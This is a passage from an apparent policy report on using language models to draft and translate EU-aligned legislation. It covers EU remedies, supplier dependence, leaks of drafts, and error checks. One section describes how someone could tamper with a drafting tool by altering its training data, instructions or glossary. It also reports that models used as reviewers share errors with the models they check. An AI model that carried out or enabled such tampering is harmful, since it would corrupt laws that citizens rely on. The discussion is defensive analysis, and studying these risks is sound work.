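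If the labour code simply limits "working time" to 48 hours, a judge can count overtime as working time. That reading would probably fail in the example, because the code there expressly allows eight hours of overtime on top of the 48.

The worker could then rely on the directive itself, which lawyers call direct effect. Once the transposition deadline has passed, individuals can invoke a provision that is unconditional and sufficiently precise, but only against the state, which the Court takes to include public employers. In *Pfeiffer* (2004) it found the 48-hour limit precise enough, but the rescue workers could not enforce it directly because their employer, the German Red Cross, was a private body. Günter Fuß, a firefighter who had worked 54 hours a week for the city of Halle, could enforce the limit directly because his employer was public. The factory worker's claim would therefore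 depend on whether the factory's owner was public or private.

If the factory is private, the worker can still ask the state for compensation. In *Francovich* (1991), employees of insolvent Italian firms went without wages that a directive was meant to guarantee, because Italy had not transposed it. The Court held that a state must pay if the directive was meant to give individuals rights, it is clear what those rights are from the directive, and the state's breach caused the loss. If the state transposed the directive incorrectly, the breach must also be "sufficiently serious". Judges consider, among other things, how clear the EU rule was and whether the mistake was excusable.

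The United Kingdom escaped liability in *British Telecommunications* (1996) because it had misread an imprecisely worded directive in good faith, and other states had read it the same way. That defence would be weak for a breach of the Working Time Directive's 48-hour weekly limit, which expressly includes overtime. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that Fuß, a German firefighter who had worked beyond that limit, was entitled to compensation.

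The Commission can also bring infringement proceedings, but these do not compensate the worker. If a state does not comply with a judgment against it, the Court of Justice of the European Union can order a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both, and the money goes to the EU budget. The Court notes that the Lisbon Treaty strengthened this system. In October 2025 it ordered Greece to pay for failing to comply with a 2014 judgment, according to a list of press releases from International Democracy Watch.

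Since the Lisbon Treaty, the Court can impose penalties in its first judgment, but only on a state that has failed to notify its transposition measures. If a state has notified a law that transposes the directive incorrectly, the Commission has to win a second case before the Court can impose penalties. A ministry that is about to miss a deadline therefore has a financial reason to submit a complete law, even a poor one.

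None of this would help the farmer in the same example, who lost the long harvest weeks. The national rule is stricter than the directive but does not breach it, so only parliament can correct the mistake.

### What protects a citizen before accession?

Direct effect, liability under *Francovich*, infringement penalties and the duty in *Marleasing* all depend on EU membership. Courts in a candidate state cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice. Even after Hungary joined, the Court declined in *Ynos* (2006) to interpret a directive for a Hungarian contract dispute because the facts dated from before accession. If the factory worker's country joined after five years of 56-hour weeks, EU law would cover only the weeks after it joined.

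Until then, protection must come from domestic law and human rights law. The worker can argue that the statute breaches the national constitution, or ask members of parliament to change it. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Albania, Moldova, Montenegro and Ukraine, requires laws that restrict the rights it protects to be accessible and foreseeable. This requirement may help against an unintelligible statute, but it would do little against a clear one that departs from a directive.

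An association agreement with the EU gives individuals little help against a wrongly transposed law. Albania's constitution ranks ratified treaties above ordinary statutes, but Albania's agreement obliges the country only to endeavour to make its laws gradually compatible with EU law. That obligation is too vague to be of much use to an individual. Judges may still choose to read national law in line with EU law, as Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did before Poland joined the EU in 2004. The Commission can object to a law during accession negotiations, but a citizen cannot rely on that objection in court.

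### Does it matter that a machine made the error?

No court is known to have ruled on an EU translation or a transposing law because a language model wrote it. Under existing principles, it should make little difference whether a person or a model made the mistake. Each published language version is equally authentic, whoever translated it. A state is liable for a breach no matter which of its bodies caused it, and it cannot use its internal practices to excuse a failure to transpose.

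A ministry could try to argue that the mistake was excusable because a capable model had made it. *British Telecommunications* gives little support for this, because the excuse in that case rested on the directive's imprecise wording and not on how the government had read it. If several models and several states misread a provision in the same way, that might be some evidence that the wording was unclear. But if the directive was clear and nobody compared it with the draft, using a model would probably make the mistake look less excusable.

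Whether the text is really parliament's own is more disputed. The usual answer is that the vote makes it so. Members of parliament have always passed laws that civil servants, lobbyists or foreign legislatures wrote, and few read every line. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that legislators need only intend to enact the text as their legal culture would ordinarily understand it. On this view, the ordinance that ChatGPT wrote for Porto Alegre is as much the council's law as any other, even though the councillors did not know ChatGPT had written it.

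The opposing view is that voting for a text normally relies on somebody having understood it. Members trust the committee, the committee trusts the ministry, and the ministry trusts its drafter, who can explain why a provision is there. If a model wrote the provision and nobody examined it, no one can give that explanation. Richard Ekins, in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), holds that a legislature acts on a reasoned plan that its members can grasp. Such a plan is hard to find behind a clause that no one considered.

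Judges often use a bill's explanatory memorandum to work out what parliament wanted. If a model wrote both the bill and the memorandum, the memorandum may repeat the bill's mistake, and a judge could take the repetition as proof that parliament intended the mistaken wording.

Transposed law is partly protected from this problem. Judges in member states presume that a legislature transposing a directive meant to comply with it, and the directive gives them a purpose that people did negotiate. The presumption does not help with matters that the directive leaves to each state. If a model adds a 60-day time limit and the memorandum wrongly attributes it to the EU, parliament can enact a limit that nobody chose. A judge who finds no such limit in the directive will normally still have to apply the national one, because a clear rule is usually valid even if the legislature passed it for a mistaken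 reason.

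## What does a state risk when its law-drafting depends on an outside supplier?

The best-documented risk is losing access to the model. Suppliers retire language models after a year or two, and in June 2026 a US government order led one company to switch off two models for all its customers on the same day. There is much less evidence about the risks of tampering, leaks of unpublished drafts, and the loss of staff who could do the work without the tool.

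### Models that change or disappear

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in the model's version name. A tool built for Albania's tender, which covered almost three years, would probably have to switch models once or twice in that time. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. But on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, without stating a reason in its schedule.

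The date a model is withdrawn also depends on who hosts it. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, ended standard access to two versions on 31 March, and software that still calls them gets only error messages. Customers who get one of those versions directly from OpenAI can use it until January.

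When a supplier replaces a model, the new one is usually better, but the same prompt will produce a different text and the ministry's old tests will no longer apply. The ministry can't assume that each new model is safer, because Liu and colleagues found a rise in ChatGPT's invented citations between 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the results. A ministry could have the new model translate 500 provisions whose translations lawyers have already approved. If 100 of the new translations are worded differently, a lawyer has to read each pair and decide whether the difference changes the law. This would take perhaps a few days, provided that the ministry kept the approved versions.

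A state that has trained a supplier's model further on national law can lose more when the supplier retires the model, because the trained version goes with it. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will not let customers train new versions on its self-service platform. A ministry that had trained GPT-4.1 on its approved legal vocabulary would lose that work eight days later and could not repeat the training on the successor through that platform.

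A ministry also cannot reproduce old results once the supplier retires the model. Suppose a court finds in 2029 that the model wrongly marked a provision as "complies" in a 2026 table of concordance. The quickest way to check for the same mistake elsewhere would be to run the same prompt on similar provisions. Without the model, lawyers would have to reread every table it filled in. A human drafter would not write the same text twice either, but colleagues could ask how that person had read the directive.

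### Access cut off by a company or a government

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

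The government feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards against using Fable for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it knew of only minor findings, which other public models could match.

A ministry abroad could not have foreseen the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's letter required a licence for any export of the models. The department does not publish such letters. It often uses them to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

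Anthropic had restored access worldwide by 1 July. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The damage to a foreign ministry would have been small, because Fable had been on sale for only a few days, Anthropic's other models kept working, and drafting a law takes months. The same order would do far more harm if it covered a model that a ministry had relied on for two years, or if it came in the last weeks before an accession deadline.

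Even the EU has had to ask for access to the newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos, which has far-reaching hacking abilities, to a small group of mainly US companies. The Commission then tried for weeks without success to get access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI did offer the Commission its latest model in May.

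The US government would probably have to approve any EU access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to an unnamed source in the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*. The EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 in September (Newman 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

The Commission wanted Mythos for security work, not for legal drafting, which older models can do. Unlike a candidate state, the Commission also has enforcement powers over AI companies. These began in August, and its spokesperson said they would secure access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

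Cloud companies can also cut off customers, whichever model those customers use. In 2025, heise's *Criminal Court* reported that Microsoft had blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft disputes this (heise, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*).

EU sanctions can also lead to an interruption of service. According to Lawfare, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with Russian ties, for several days after new EU sanctions against Russia. Using a European host therefore changes which government could interrupt the service. That is probably the safer choice for a state trying to join the EU.

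Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property (Blancato, *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, 2026). The European Commission responded to this dependence on foreign technology with a Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies behind its hospitals and energy grids (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026).

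The European Commission has proposed a law on cloud services and AI that would define four levels of protection for the services public bodies buy. The lowest requires infrastructure in the EU, and the highest requires full control of the supply chain without outside interference, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. If the EU adopts the law, it will become part of the acquis, the body of EU law that candidate countries must adopt, and a ministry in a candidate country that buys a drafting tool now may have to replace it before the country joins.

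### Unpublished drafts on a supplier's servers

When an official pastes an unpublished bill or negotiating paper into a model hosted abroad, the host receives a copy, which its staff, a foreign court or an intruder might then obtain. A fuel importer who saw a tax bill early could stock up before the tax rose. In accession talks, the other side would benefit from knowing the shortest transition period that the government would accept. Sending a directive to a supplier for translation reveals almost nothing, because EU legislation is public.

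Suppliers can also change how long they keep customer data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to require 30-day retention of this data so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It acknowledged that the change hurt its relations with customers. No government is known to have had a negotiating position leak through a language model, though such a leak might never be discovered.

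The European Commission's GPT@EC tool offers several models for different tasks and levels of sensitivity. Staff can use it with internal information without sharing that information outside the Commission, according to the Commission's *Commission launches new general-purpose AI tool* (2024). In the pilot, some models could run on the Commission's own computers and others in a public cloud, according to the European Ombudsman. A ministry could divide its work the same way, using a commercial model for EU acts and a model on its own computers for drafts and negotiating papers.

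### Tampering and shared mistakes

Someone could change what a drafting tool writes without editing any bill, by altering its training data, standing instructions, glossary or database of laws. For example, a glossary entry that defined "operator" to exclude state-owned companies could weaken every environmental law drafted with it. No one is known to have tampered with a government's drafting tool.

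An accidental slant in training would spread in the same way. Suppose 60 acts, about a year's work in Albania before it had its AI module, each contain a phrase that a drafter misreads 5% of the time. If different people draft them, about three acts will be wrong. If one model drafts them all and has a 5% chance of having learned the wrong reading, the average is still three, but either all 60 acts are wrong or none are. Comparing the new laws with each other would not reveal the error, because they would all contain it. Once somebody found it, though, the ministry would know which other acts to correct.

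A ministry also can't see why a foreign supplier has changed its model. When the US government lifted its restrictions on Fable, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Bove reported. The dispute concerned cybersecurity, and there is no sign that it affected how Fable handles legislation.

People inside the government could also tamper with a tool. Albanian prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency behind Albania's AI minister, with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The investigation continues, and prosecutors have not indicted anyone, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

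The tenders under investigation do not include the development of Diella, the government's AI assistant, which Rama made a minister in 2025. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by Alfa Press, the case has still raised the question of whether insiders could program Diella to ignore evidence of corruption. There is no known allegation that anyone has tampered with Diella or the module for EU law.

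### Losing the people who could do the work

Acting on Rama's 2023 promise to do without translators would be risky. Scan TV reported that the module significantly reduces the need for manual translation, but that humans remain irreplaceable. A ministry can lose its experts without dismissing anyone. If it has ten experienced drafters, loses 10% of them a year and hires no replacements, it will have about six after five years (10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9). New recruits will also learn less if they mostly approve a model's drafts instead of writing their own.

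There is no known study of how AI affects the skills of legislative drafters or legal translators. The effect could be positive if a ministry uses the time saved to give junior staff harder work. But a loss of skills would make every other risk worse. A three-week shutdown, for example, is a much bigger problem for a ministry that no longer has translators who can take over. The state still needs translators after accession, because the EU keeps adopting laws and somebody has to check them in the new language.

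### What is public about Albania's supplier

There is more public information about Diella than about the module that translates EU law and compares it with Albanian law.

| | Diella, the citizens' assistant | Module for EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Built with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, according to AKSHI's director at its launch | Not public |
| Host | Probably Microsoft Azure | Not public |
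| Contract | No financial details at the launch | Ceiling of about €2.6 million in the second tender, nine months to build and two years to maintain; no public document is known to name the winner |
| Actual cost | Withheld by AKSHI | Withheld by AKSHI |

Diella is Albania's virtual assistant for government e-services. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, found no official document confirming its current model or host, though several signs pointed to OpenAI and Azure. It warned that using these suppliers could deepen the dependence on foreign technology that the EU is trying to reduce.

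AKSHI's partnership with Microsoft does not show that Microsoft supplies the module for EU law. AKSHI told Mazelliu and colleagues that its AI systems use certified cloud infrastructure controlled by the state. If the module runs on Azure, as Diella appears to, AKSHI needs to explain how the state controls a cloud that Microsoft owns. If the module's two years of maintenance began when the government presented it in early 2025, they will end in early 2027, when Albania hopes to be finishing its negotiations. There is no public plan for what happens after the maintenance contract ends.

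More is public about GPT@EC, because people can request documents from the Commission. Luca Zorloni twice asked for the list of models, the contracts with AI companies and any evaluations (Zorloni, 2024, *Request of FOIA for the GTP@EC*; Zorloni, 2026). The Commission released a 2020 cloud contract with its security and service terms, and order forms under a general software contract. It seems to buy at least part of the service through existing agreements, though no AI company appears in the titles of the listed files.

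### What the alternatives cost

A candidate state cannot use GPT@EC, which is for EU staff, but it can offer its drafters several models, as GPT@EC does. If one supplier withdraws, the ministry can switch to another. However, it has to test every model it might use, and two models may produce different terms for the same concept unless the ministry gives both the same glossary.

The European Commission offers free language tools to public administrations in the EU and in countries affiliated with its Digital Europe funding programme, so some candidate states may be able to use them. The tools include eTranslation and one that finds reporting duties in legal acts. Albania's AKSHI is a partner in a project under the programme, according to the Chamber of Commerce and Industry of Tirana's *AI4DigiT*, so Albanian ministries may qualify, though there is no public confirmation.

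The Commission says nobody uses the data from these tools to train commercial models. But the Commission also assesses candidates' laws and takes part in the accession talks, so a candidate government may not want to upload its negotiating papers to them.

The Commission's new language model is not yet an option for ministries outside the EU. Slator reported that it outperformed Mixtral, the model the Commission built it from, in every language tested, but Mixtral's results in the test by Das and colleagues make that a modest standard. Adding Albanian or Macedonian could also weaken the new model in other languages. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, warns that models tend to lose ability in languages they learned earlier when they are trained on new ones.

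A ministry could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. No supplier could switch off the ministry's copy, drafts would stay on the ministry's own computers, and the ministry could keep the old version to reproduce earlier results. GWDG, a German academic computing centre, runs such models and stores no prompts, according to its *Available Models* page. But it regularly upgrades the models it offers, so a ministry that shared a centre like this would still need the centre to keep old versions.

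The main drawback of running a downloaded model is lower quality, since the small models that are easiest to run usually make more mistakes. Larger models are better but need more expensive computers and people who can maintain them. Downloading a model also doesn't remove any slant it acquired in training. The state would face these problems mainly with sensitive texts, because it could still send the public acquis to a stronger commercial model.

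*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) surveys national models, which are meant to close the gap in small languages. Some teams train a model from scratch, while others adapt an existing open model, which is cheaper. Bulgaria's BgGPT did better than ChatGPT on some school exams in December 2024, but that is weak evidence of how well it would translate a regulation.

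The survey puts the Bulgarian government's investment at $100 million, more than 30 times the ceiling of Albania's tender, though the investment probably covers more than this one model. Serbia chose a narrower project, COMtext.SR, which analyses Serbian legal texts and is meant to help with EU alignment but does not draft laws.

States that share a language, or nearly do, could split the cost of a legal model. Serbia and Montenegro are the obvious pair, and they could use Croatia's translation of the acquis as training text. Albania's natural partner would be Kosovo, which also wants to join the EU and has Albanian as an official language.

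## Which checks catch which errors?

Software can reliably catch errors that are visible in the text, such as a reference to an article that does not exist. Only a lawyer who compares the draft with the directive has a chance of catching every kind of error, but people miss many errors when they have already seen a machine's answer. Checking the draft with a second language model helps less than one would expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

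### How many errors get through a review

Suppose a drafting tool makes one error in every 200 provisions, and a law has 200 provisions. The law will contain one error on average, though some such laws will have none and others several. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/200)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If reviewers find four out of five errors, one provision in 1,000 is still wrong. The chance that a 200-provision law contains at least one error falls to 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A ministry that adopts 60 such laws a year would send about 11 to parliament with at least one error.

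Checking a random sample cannot prove that a law has no errors. If a lawyer finds no errors in 300 sampled provisions, the ministry can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, because if the rate were 1%, a sample that size would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a law of 200 provisions would have two errors on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the lawyer would need to check about 3,000 provisions and find no errors. Sampling is better for rejecting a bad tool, because a tool that gets 5% of provisions wrong would produce about 15 errors in a sample of 300.

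All these figures assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one provision makes a mistake in the next no more likely. A model that misreads a phrase will often misread it throughout an act, which makes samples less informative. If a lawyer takes *m* provisions from each act and the errors within an act have a correlation of ρ, a sample of *n* provisions is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

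independent ones. With 30 provisions from each of ten acts and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 provisions are worth about 77. A clean sample would then show only that the error rate is below about 4%.

### Human revision

A reviser reads the source and the draft side by side and corrects the draft. This is the most flexible check, because a lawyer can notice problems missing from a checklist. But two competent revisers may disagree. In the test by Niklaus and colleagues, Swiss legal experts sometimes disagreed even though they had settled in advance how many points to deduct for each kind of mistake. Their agreement was 0.56 for laws and 0.41 for summaries of court decisions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

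There is very little evidence on what share of planted errors lawyers find in a legal text. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduces a programming language for writing laws as computer code and reports a trial with 18 law graduate students. The students compared part of a US tax law with its code, in which the researchers had replaced "at most" (≤) with "at least" (≥). After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven had spotted the error.

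The students had no programming experience and did not know US tax law, so a lawyer who reviews a statute in a familiar field should do better. The researchers found the result encouraging for students who had received a two-hour introduction. But five students approved the code without seeing the error, which suggests that a ministry should treat a reviewer's signature as weak evidence. The error was also realistic, since the Romanian version of the state aid rules contained a similar reversal for more than six years.

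Reviewers may do worse when a machine has already proposed an answer. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

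A lawyer has an advantage over a radiologist because the lawyer can compare the draft with the directive. But a lawyer who receives a table of concordance already marked "complies" is in a similar position to the radiologists and may look for reasons to agree. Reading and grading the national provision before seeing the model's grade would avoid this, but it would use up most of the time the model saves.

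Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse, although no known experiment has measured this for legislation. The Commission's Polish translators edited machine output at about 1,150 words an hour. At that speed, a 10,000-word directive takes almost nine hours of uninterrupted work. A reviser with three hours would have to work about three times as fast, and would be tempted to stop looking up cross-references, the slowest part of the translators' work.

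A ministry can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many they find. It needs to plant a fair number to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer finds 16 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

### Citations, numbers and defined terms

Some checks need no judgement, so a ministry can leave them to ordinary software with fixed rules. The software gives the same result every time and checks page 90 as thoroughly as page 1, which leaves reviewers more time to check the meaning of the text.

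A citation checker extracts each reference from a draft and looks it up in a database of laws. It can catch citations to articles that do not exist and, if the database records repeals, to acts that are no longer in force. It cannot detect a citation to an existing but incorrect article, so it would miss many of the wrong citations in Alrajeh's test on Saudi law.

The checker is more useful if it prints the heading of the cited provision beside the reference. One EU regulation cited the act that set up the securities authority instead of the act that set up the banking authority. A simple look-up would have passed the reference because the cited act exists, but a reviewer who saw the word "securities" in a rule about banks would probably have stopped to check it.

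A number checker lists the figures in each article of the source and the translation and reports any differences. It would catch 30 days becoming 90, provided it treats "ten" and "10" as the same. It would miss a deadline that runs from the date of a decision instead of its receipt. It would also miss the error in the 48-hour week example, because every version contained the number 48. The check is less useful for national law than for a translation, because a different number can be correct. For example, a maximum fine of 12% of turnover satisfies a directive that requires the maximum to be at least 10%.

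A term checker uses a glossary to confirm that a translation has the approved word wherever the source has a defined term. It would flag "waste owner" in an act that otherwise says "waste holder". For languages such as Ukrainian, Serbian and Albanian, it needs a list of each word's forms. If the glossary is wrong, for example because it translates the EU's concept of "worker" with the national term for someone with an employment contract, the checker won't flag the mistake in any article.

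Software can also list the modal verbs and negations in each article. This would catch many cases of "shall" turning into "may", but it would also flag correct translations that express a ban without the word "not". We know of no published figures for how many errors such tools catch in legislation. They should catch nearly all missing articles and changed numbers in a translation if the database is complete and the software recognises every way of writing a reference.

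### Back-translation

In back-translation, a person or a system translates the draft back into the source language without seeing the original, and a reviewer compares the result with the original. This lets an official who reads English but not Albanian look for errors in an Albanian text.

Back-translation works well for omissions and changes in meaning that show up in both languages. If the Polish version of the fishing rule lacks the words "must be respected", its back-translation will lack them too. In the rule on calves, the Dutch word for "chain" would have come back as "chain" instead of "tether".

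Back-translation doesn't reveal differences that exist in only one of the languages. If a Polish translator writes *albo*, which means that only one of two options may apply, the translation settles a question that the English "or" left open. The back-translation will still have "or" and match the original. The three Turkish terms that Google Translate used for "trust loan" could all be translated back as "trust loan". A term from the wrong legal system is the hardest to catch, because the national word for "employee" may well be translated back as "worker".

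Back-translation, which checks a translation by translating it back into the original language, adds errors of its own. If the first translation changes the meaning of 1% of provisions and the return translation changes 2%, a reviewer of 1,000 provisions will find about 30 differences, and about 20 of them will be false alarms. Using the same model in both directions can also hide errors. If the model has learned that an Albanian word means "permit" when lawyers use it for "licence", it can make the same mistake twice and recover the original English. There is no known measurement of the share of errors in translated legislation that back-translation catches.

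### Automatic quality estimation

Quality estimation software uses the source text to score a translation or mark the passages that are probably wrong. It doesn't need an official translation for comparison, so a ministry can use it on a newly translated act.

In the test by Thellmann and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 44% of the faulty passages. The scores imply that roughly three in four of the passages it marked were in fact faulty, against one in four for xCOMET-XXL, the only dedicated quality estimation tool in the test. In a translation with 20 faulty passages, GPT-5.2 would mark about 12 passages, nine of them correctly, and miss 11 faulty ones. xCOMET-XXL would mark about 26, six of them correctly. The test used exam-style questions, so the rates for legislation could be higher or lower.

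The same researchers ran a second test with translations that each contained one planted error, in 20 languages. With their improved instructions, Mistral Large found 71% of the errors that changed the meaning, GPT-4o mini 55% and Llama 4 36%. In the first test, Mistral Large had found only 17% of the errors that professionals marked in ordinary translations. The second test used a stricter rule for counting a match, so the rule cannot explain the higher score. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so a ministry that tests its reviewers with them may overestimate how many real errors the reviewers catch.

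Niklaus and colleagues' best single automatic judge used a small Gemini model, and its scores correlated at 0.50 with their legal experts' scores. Averaging its scores with those of GPT-4o mini raised the correlation to 0.53. The instructions mattered more than the size of the model. Judges that deducted points according to the experts' rules did better on average than judges that only gave a mark. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini were very poor judges, with very low or negative correlations, although o1 was one of the strongest translators.

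At these levels, quality estimation can help a lawyer decide which passages to read first, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest.

### A second language model as reviewer

A ministry can give a second model the directive and the draft and ask it to list missing duties, changed conditions and unsupported claims. This is cheap, and the model can quote the passages it flags so that a lawyer can check them. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

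Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models share errors when they judge other models' work. On 400 questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. When one judge was wrong, a second was also wrong roughly 62% of the time, so it corrected only about 38% of the first one's mistakes. That is 7.7 times the roughly 8% error rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

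Majority voting did not help much. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would reach the right majority verdict 98% of the time, but the figure for these three was 93%. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the formula for clustered samples they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten votes from small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the three leading models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time.

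Buying the second model from a different company made little difference. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's own models. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90% to 91.5%, below the 93% that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves. A weaker reviewer may notice something that the strong ones miss, but it will also raise more false alarms.

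*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 71 older models. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors overlapped. When the researchers used one model to mark the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself.

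Specialised reviewers may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a different kind of AI judge. The paper reports that the supplier of one decision model warns that it may interpret scope and negation too literally. Language models explicitly told to watch for both still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Scope and negation are also two of the places where a rule's meaning is most likely to drift.

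Another approach is to question the models in several ways and look for contradictions. If a model answers that a draft covers all employers and later that it exempts households, one answer must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that this fails when models share a self-consistent error. Models that all take "worker" to mean a person with an employment contract will give the same wrong answer however the lawyer phrases the question.

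None of these studies used legislation, and most of the evidence comes from choosing between short answers. Models given the directive might share fewer errors than models that answer from memory. Models might share more errors in a language such as Albanian, because different companies have probably trained on much of the same limited text.

This matters most when the drafter and the body checking the draft use similar models. GPT@EC ran on an OpenAI model in the Ombudsman's pilot, and Albania's module for EU law might use one too. In the 200-provision law, the ministry's review left an 18% chance of at least one error. A second, independent check that also found four errors in five would cut this to about 4%. If the Commission's tool missed 62% of the remaining errors, as Hossain and colleagues' judges would have, the chance would be about 12%. If it missed exactly the same errors as the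 ministry's review, the chance would stay at 18% even with the Commission's approval.

### Writing the rule as code

Legal rules often start with a general case and add exceptions later, sometimes in another article. Catala, the language the law students tested, has the same structure, so a lawyer and a programmer can write the code for each paragraph beneath its text. Writing the code forces them to choose a precise meaning for every condition, and running it shows how the rule applies to a particular person.

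*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a tax law that sets a general rate of 20%, a rate of 10% for low-income households, and a rate of 15% for households with three or more children. The law doesn't specify the rate for a low-income household with three children. A person could read each sentence and find nothing wrong, but a Catala program stops with a conflict because both exceptions apply.

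In the first real test, Merigoux and colleagues wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala and found that the results matched those of the official online simulator. They then read the simulator's source code and found that it ignored an exception for families with one child in overseas territories. The comparison had missed this error because no sample case covered such a family. The simulator's maintainers corrected it.

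Goutagny and colleagues automated the search for such cases. Their tool runs the program on one household, records which conditions applied, and then generates another household that would take a different path through the rules. For the French housing benefit for tenants, it produced 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours. It also found that the rule for shared flats conflicts with the rule for single rooms when people share a bedroom with roommates. A programmer had already found this conflict by hand, but the authorities considered the case unlikely and never said which rule applied.

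The tool also found all 20 errors that the researchers planted in the code, in about half a second each on average. But each of these errors created a gap or a conflict, for example by deleting or duplicating an exception. The tool would not flag a statute that allows a 56-hour week instead of a 48-hour one, because that error creates neither. A lawyer would have to notice it in the results of a test case. The tool makes this easier by choosing round sums of money, which are simpler to check by hand.

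Turning a rule into code can also show that the published law is wrong or incomplete. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of the same housing benefits, combined coding the rules with interviewing the officials who write them. It found that errors in published texts are a routine part of administrative work. It also found that programmers simplified rules or made them less precise unnoticed, so coding a rule to check for drift can also introduce it.

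The main obstacle to coding legislation is the labour it takes. Merigoux (2022) put the work of coding 106 pages of housing rules at 1.5 to 2 person-months, including 50 hours in which a lawyer and a programmer worked together. At that rate, coding 60 acts of the same length in a year would take eight to ten people full time. Most acts contain far less to calculate, so a ministry could code only fines, deadlines, thresholds and benefits. Code written in Catala cannot decide whether a sanction is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

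Language models could reduce the cost of translating law into code. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, had models write Catala code from French legal provisions and consider the results promising. They scored the code mainly by its similarity to code that people had written, not by running it. In one example, a model made a housing benefit rule apply until the end of December 2023 instead of the end of September. The code would have calculated some tenants' benefits under the wrong rule for three months. If the same model also drafted the law, it could make the same mistake in both, and every test would pass.

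Government use of Catala is still at an early stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* mentions two proofs of concept, with the French family benefits fund and the tax authority. Nobody is known to have used it to check the transposition of a directive.

### The checks side by side

No known study has run all these checks on the same legislation, so the entries in the table are judgements based on how each check works and on the experiments above.

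| Check | Semantic drift | Invented law | Omission | Wrong legal concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer comparing the draft with the source | Possible, but a single changed word is easy to miss | Strong if the lawyer looks up every reference | Strong with a full list of the directive's duties | Best available, if the lawyer knows both legal systems |
| Citation checker | Catches few cases | Catches missing and repealed provisions, but not real ones that are irrelevant | None | None |
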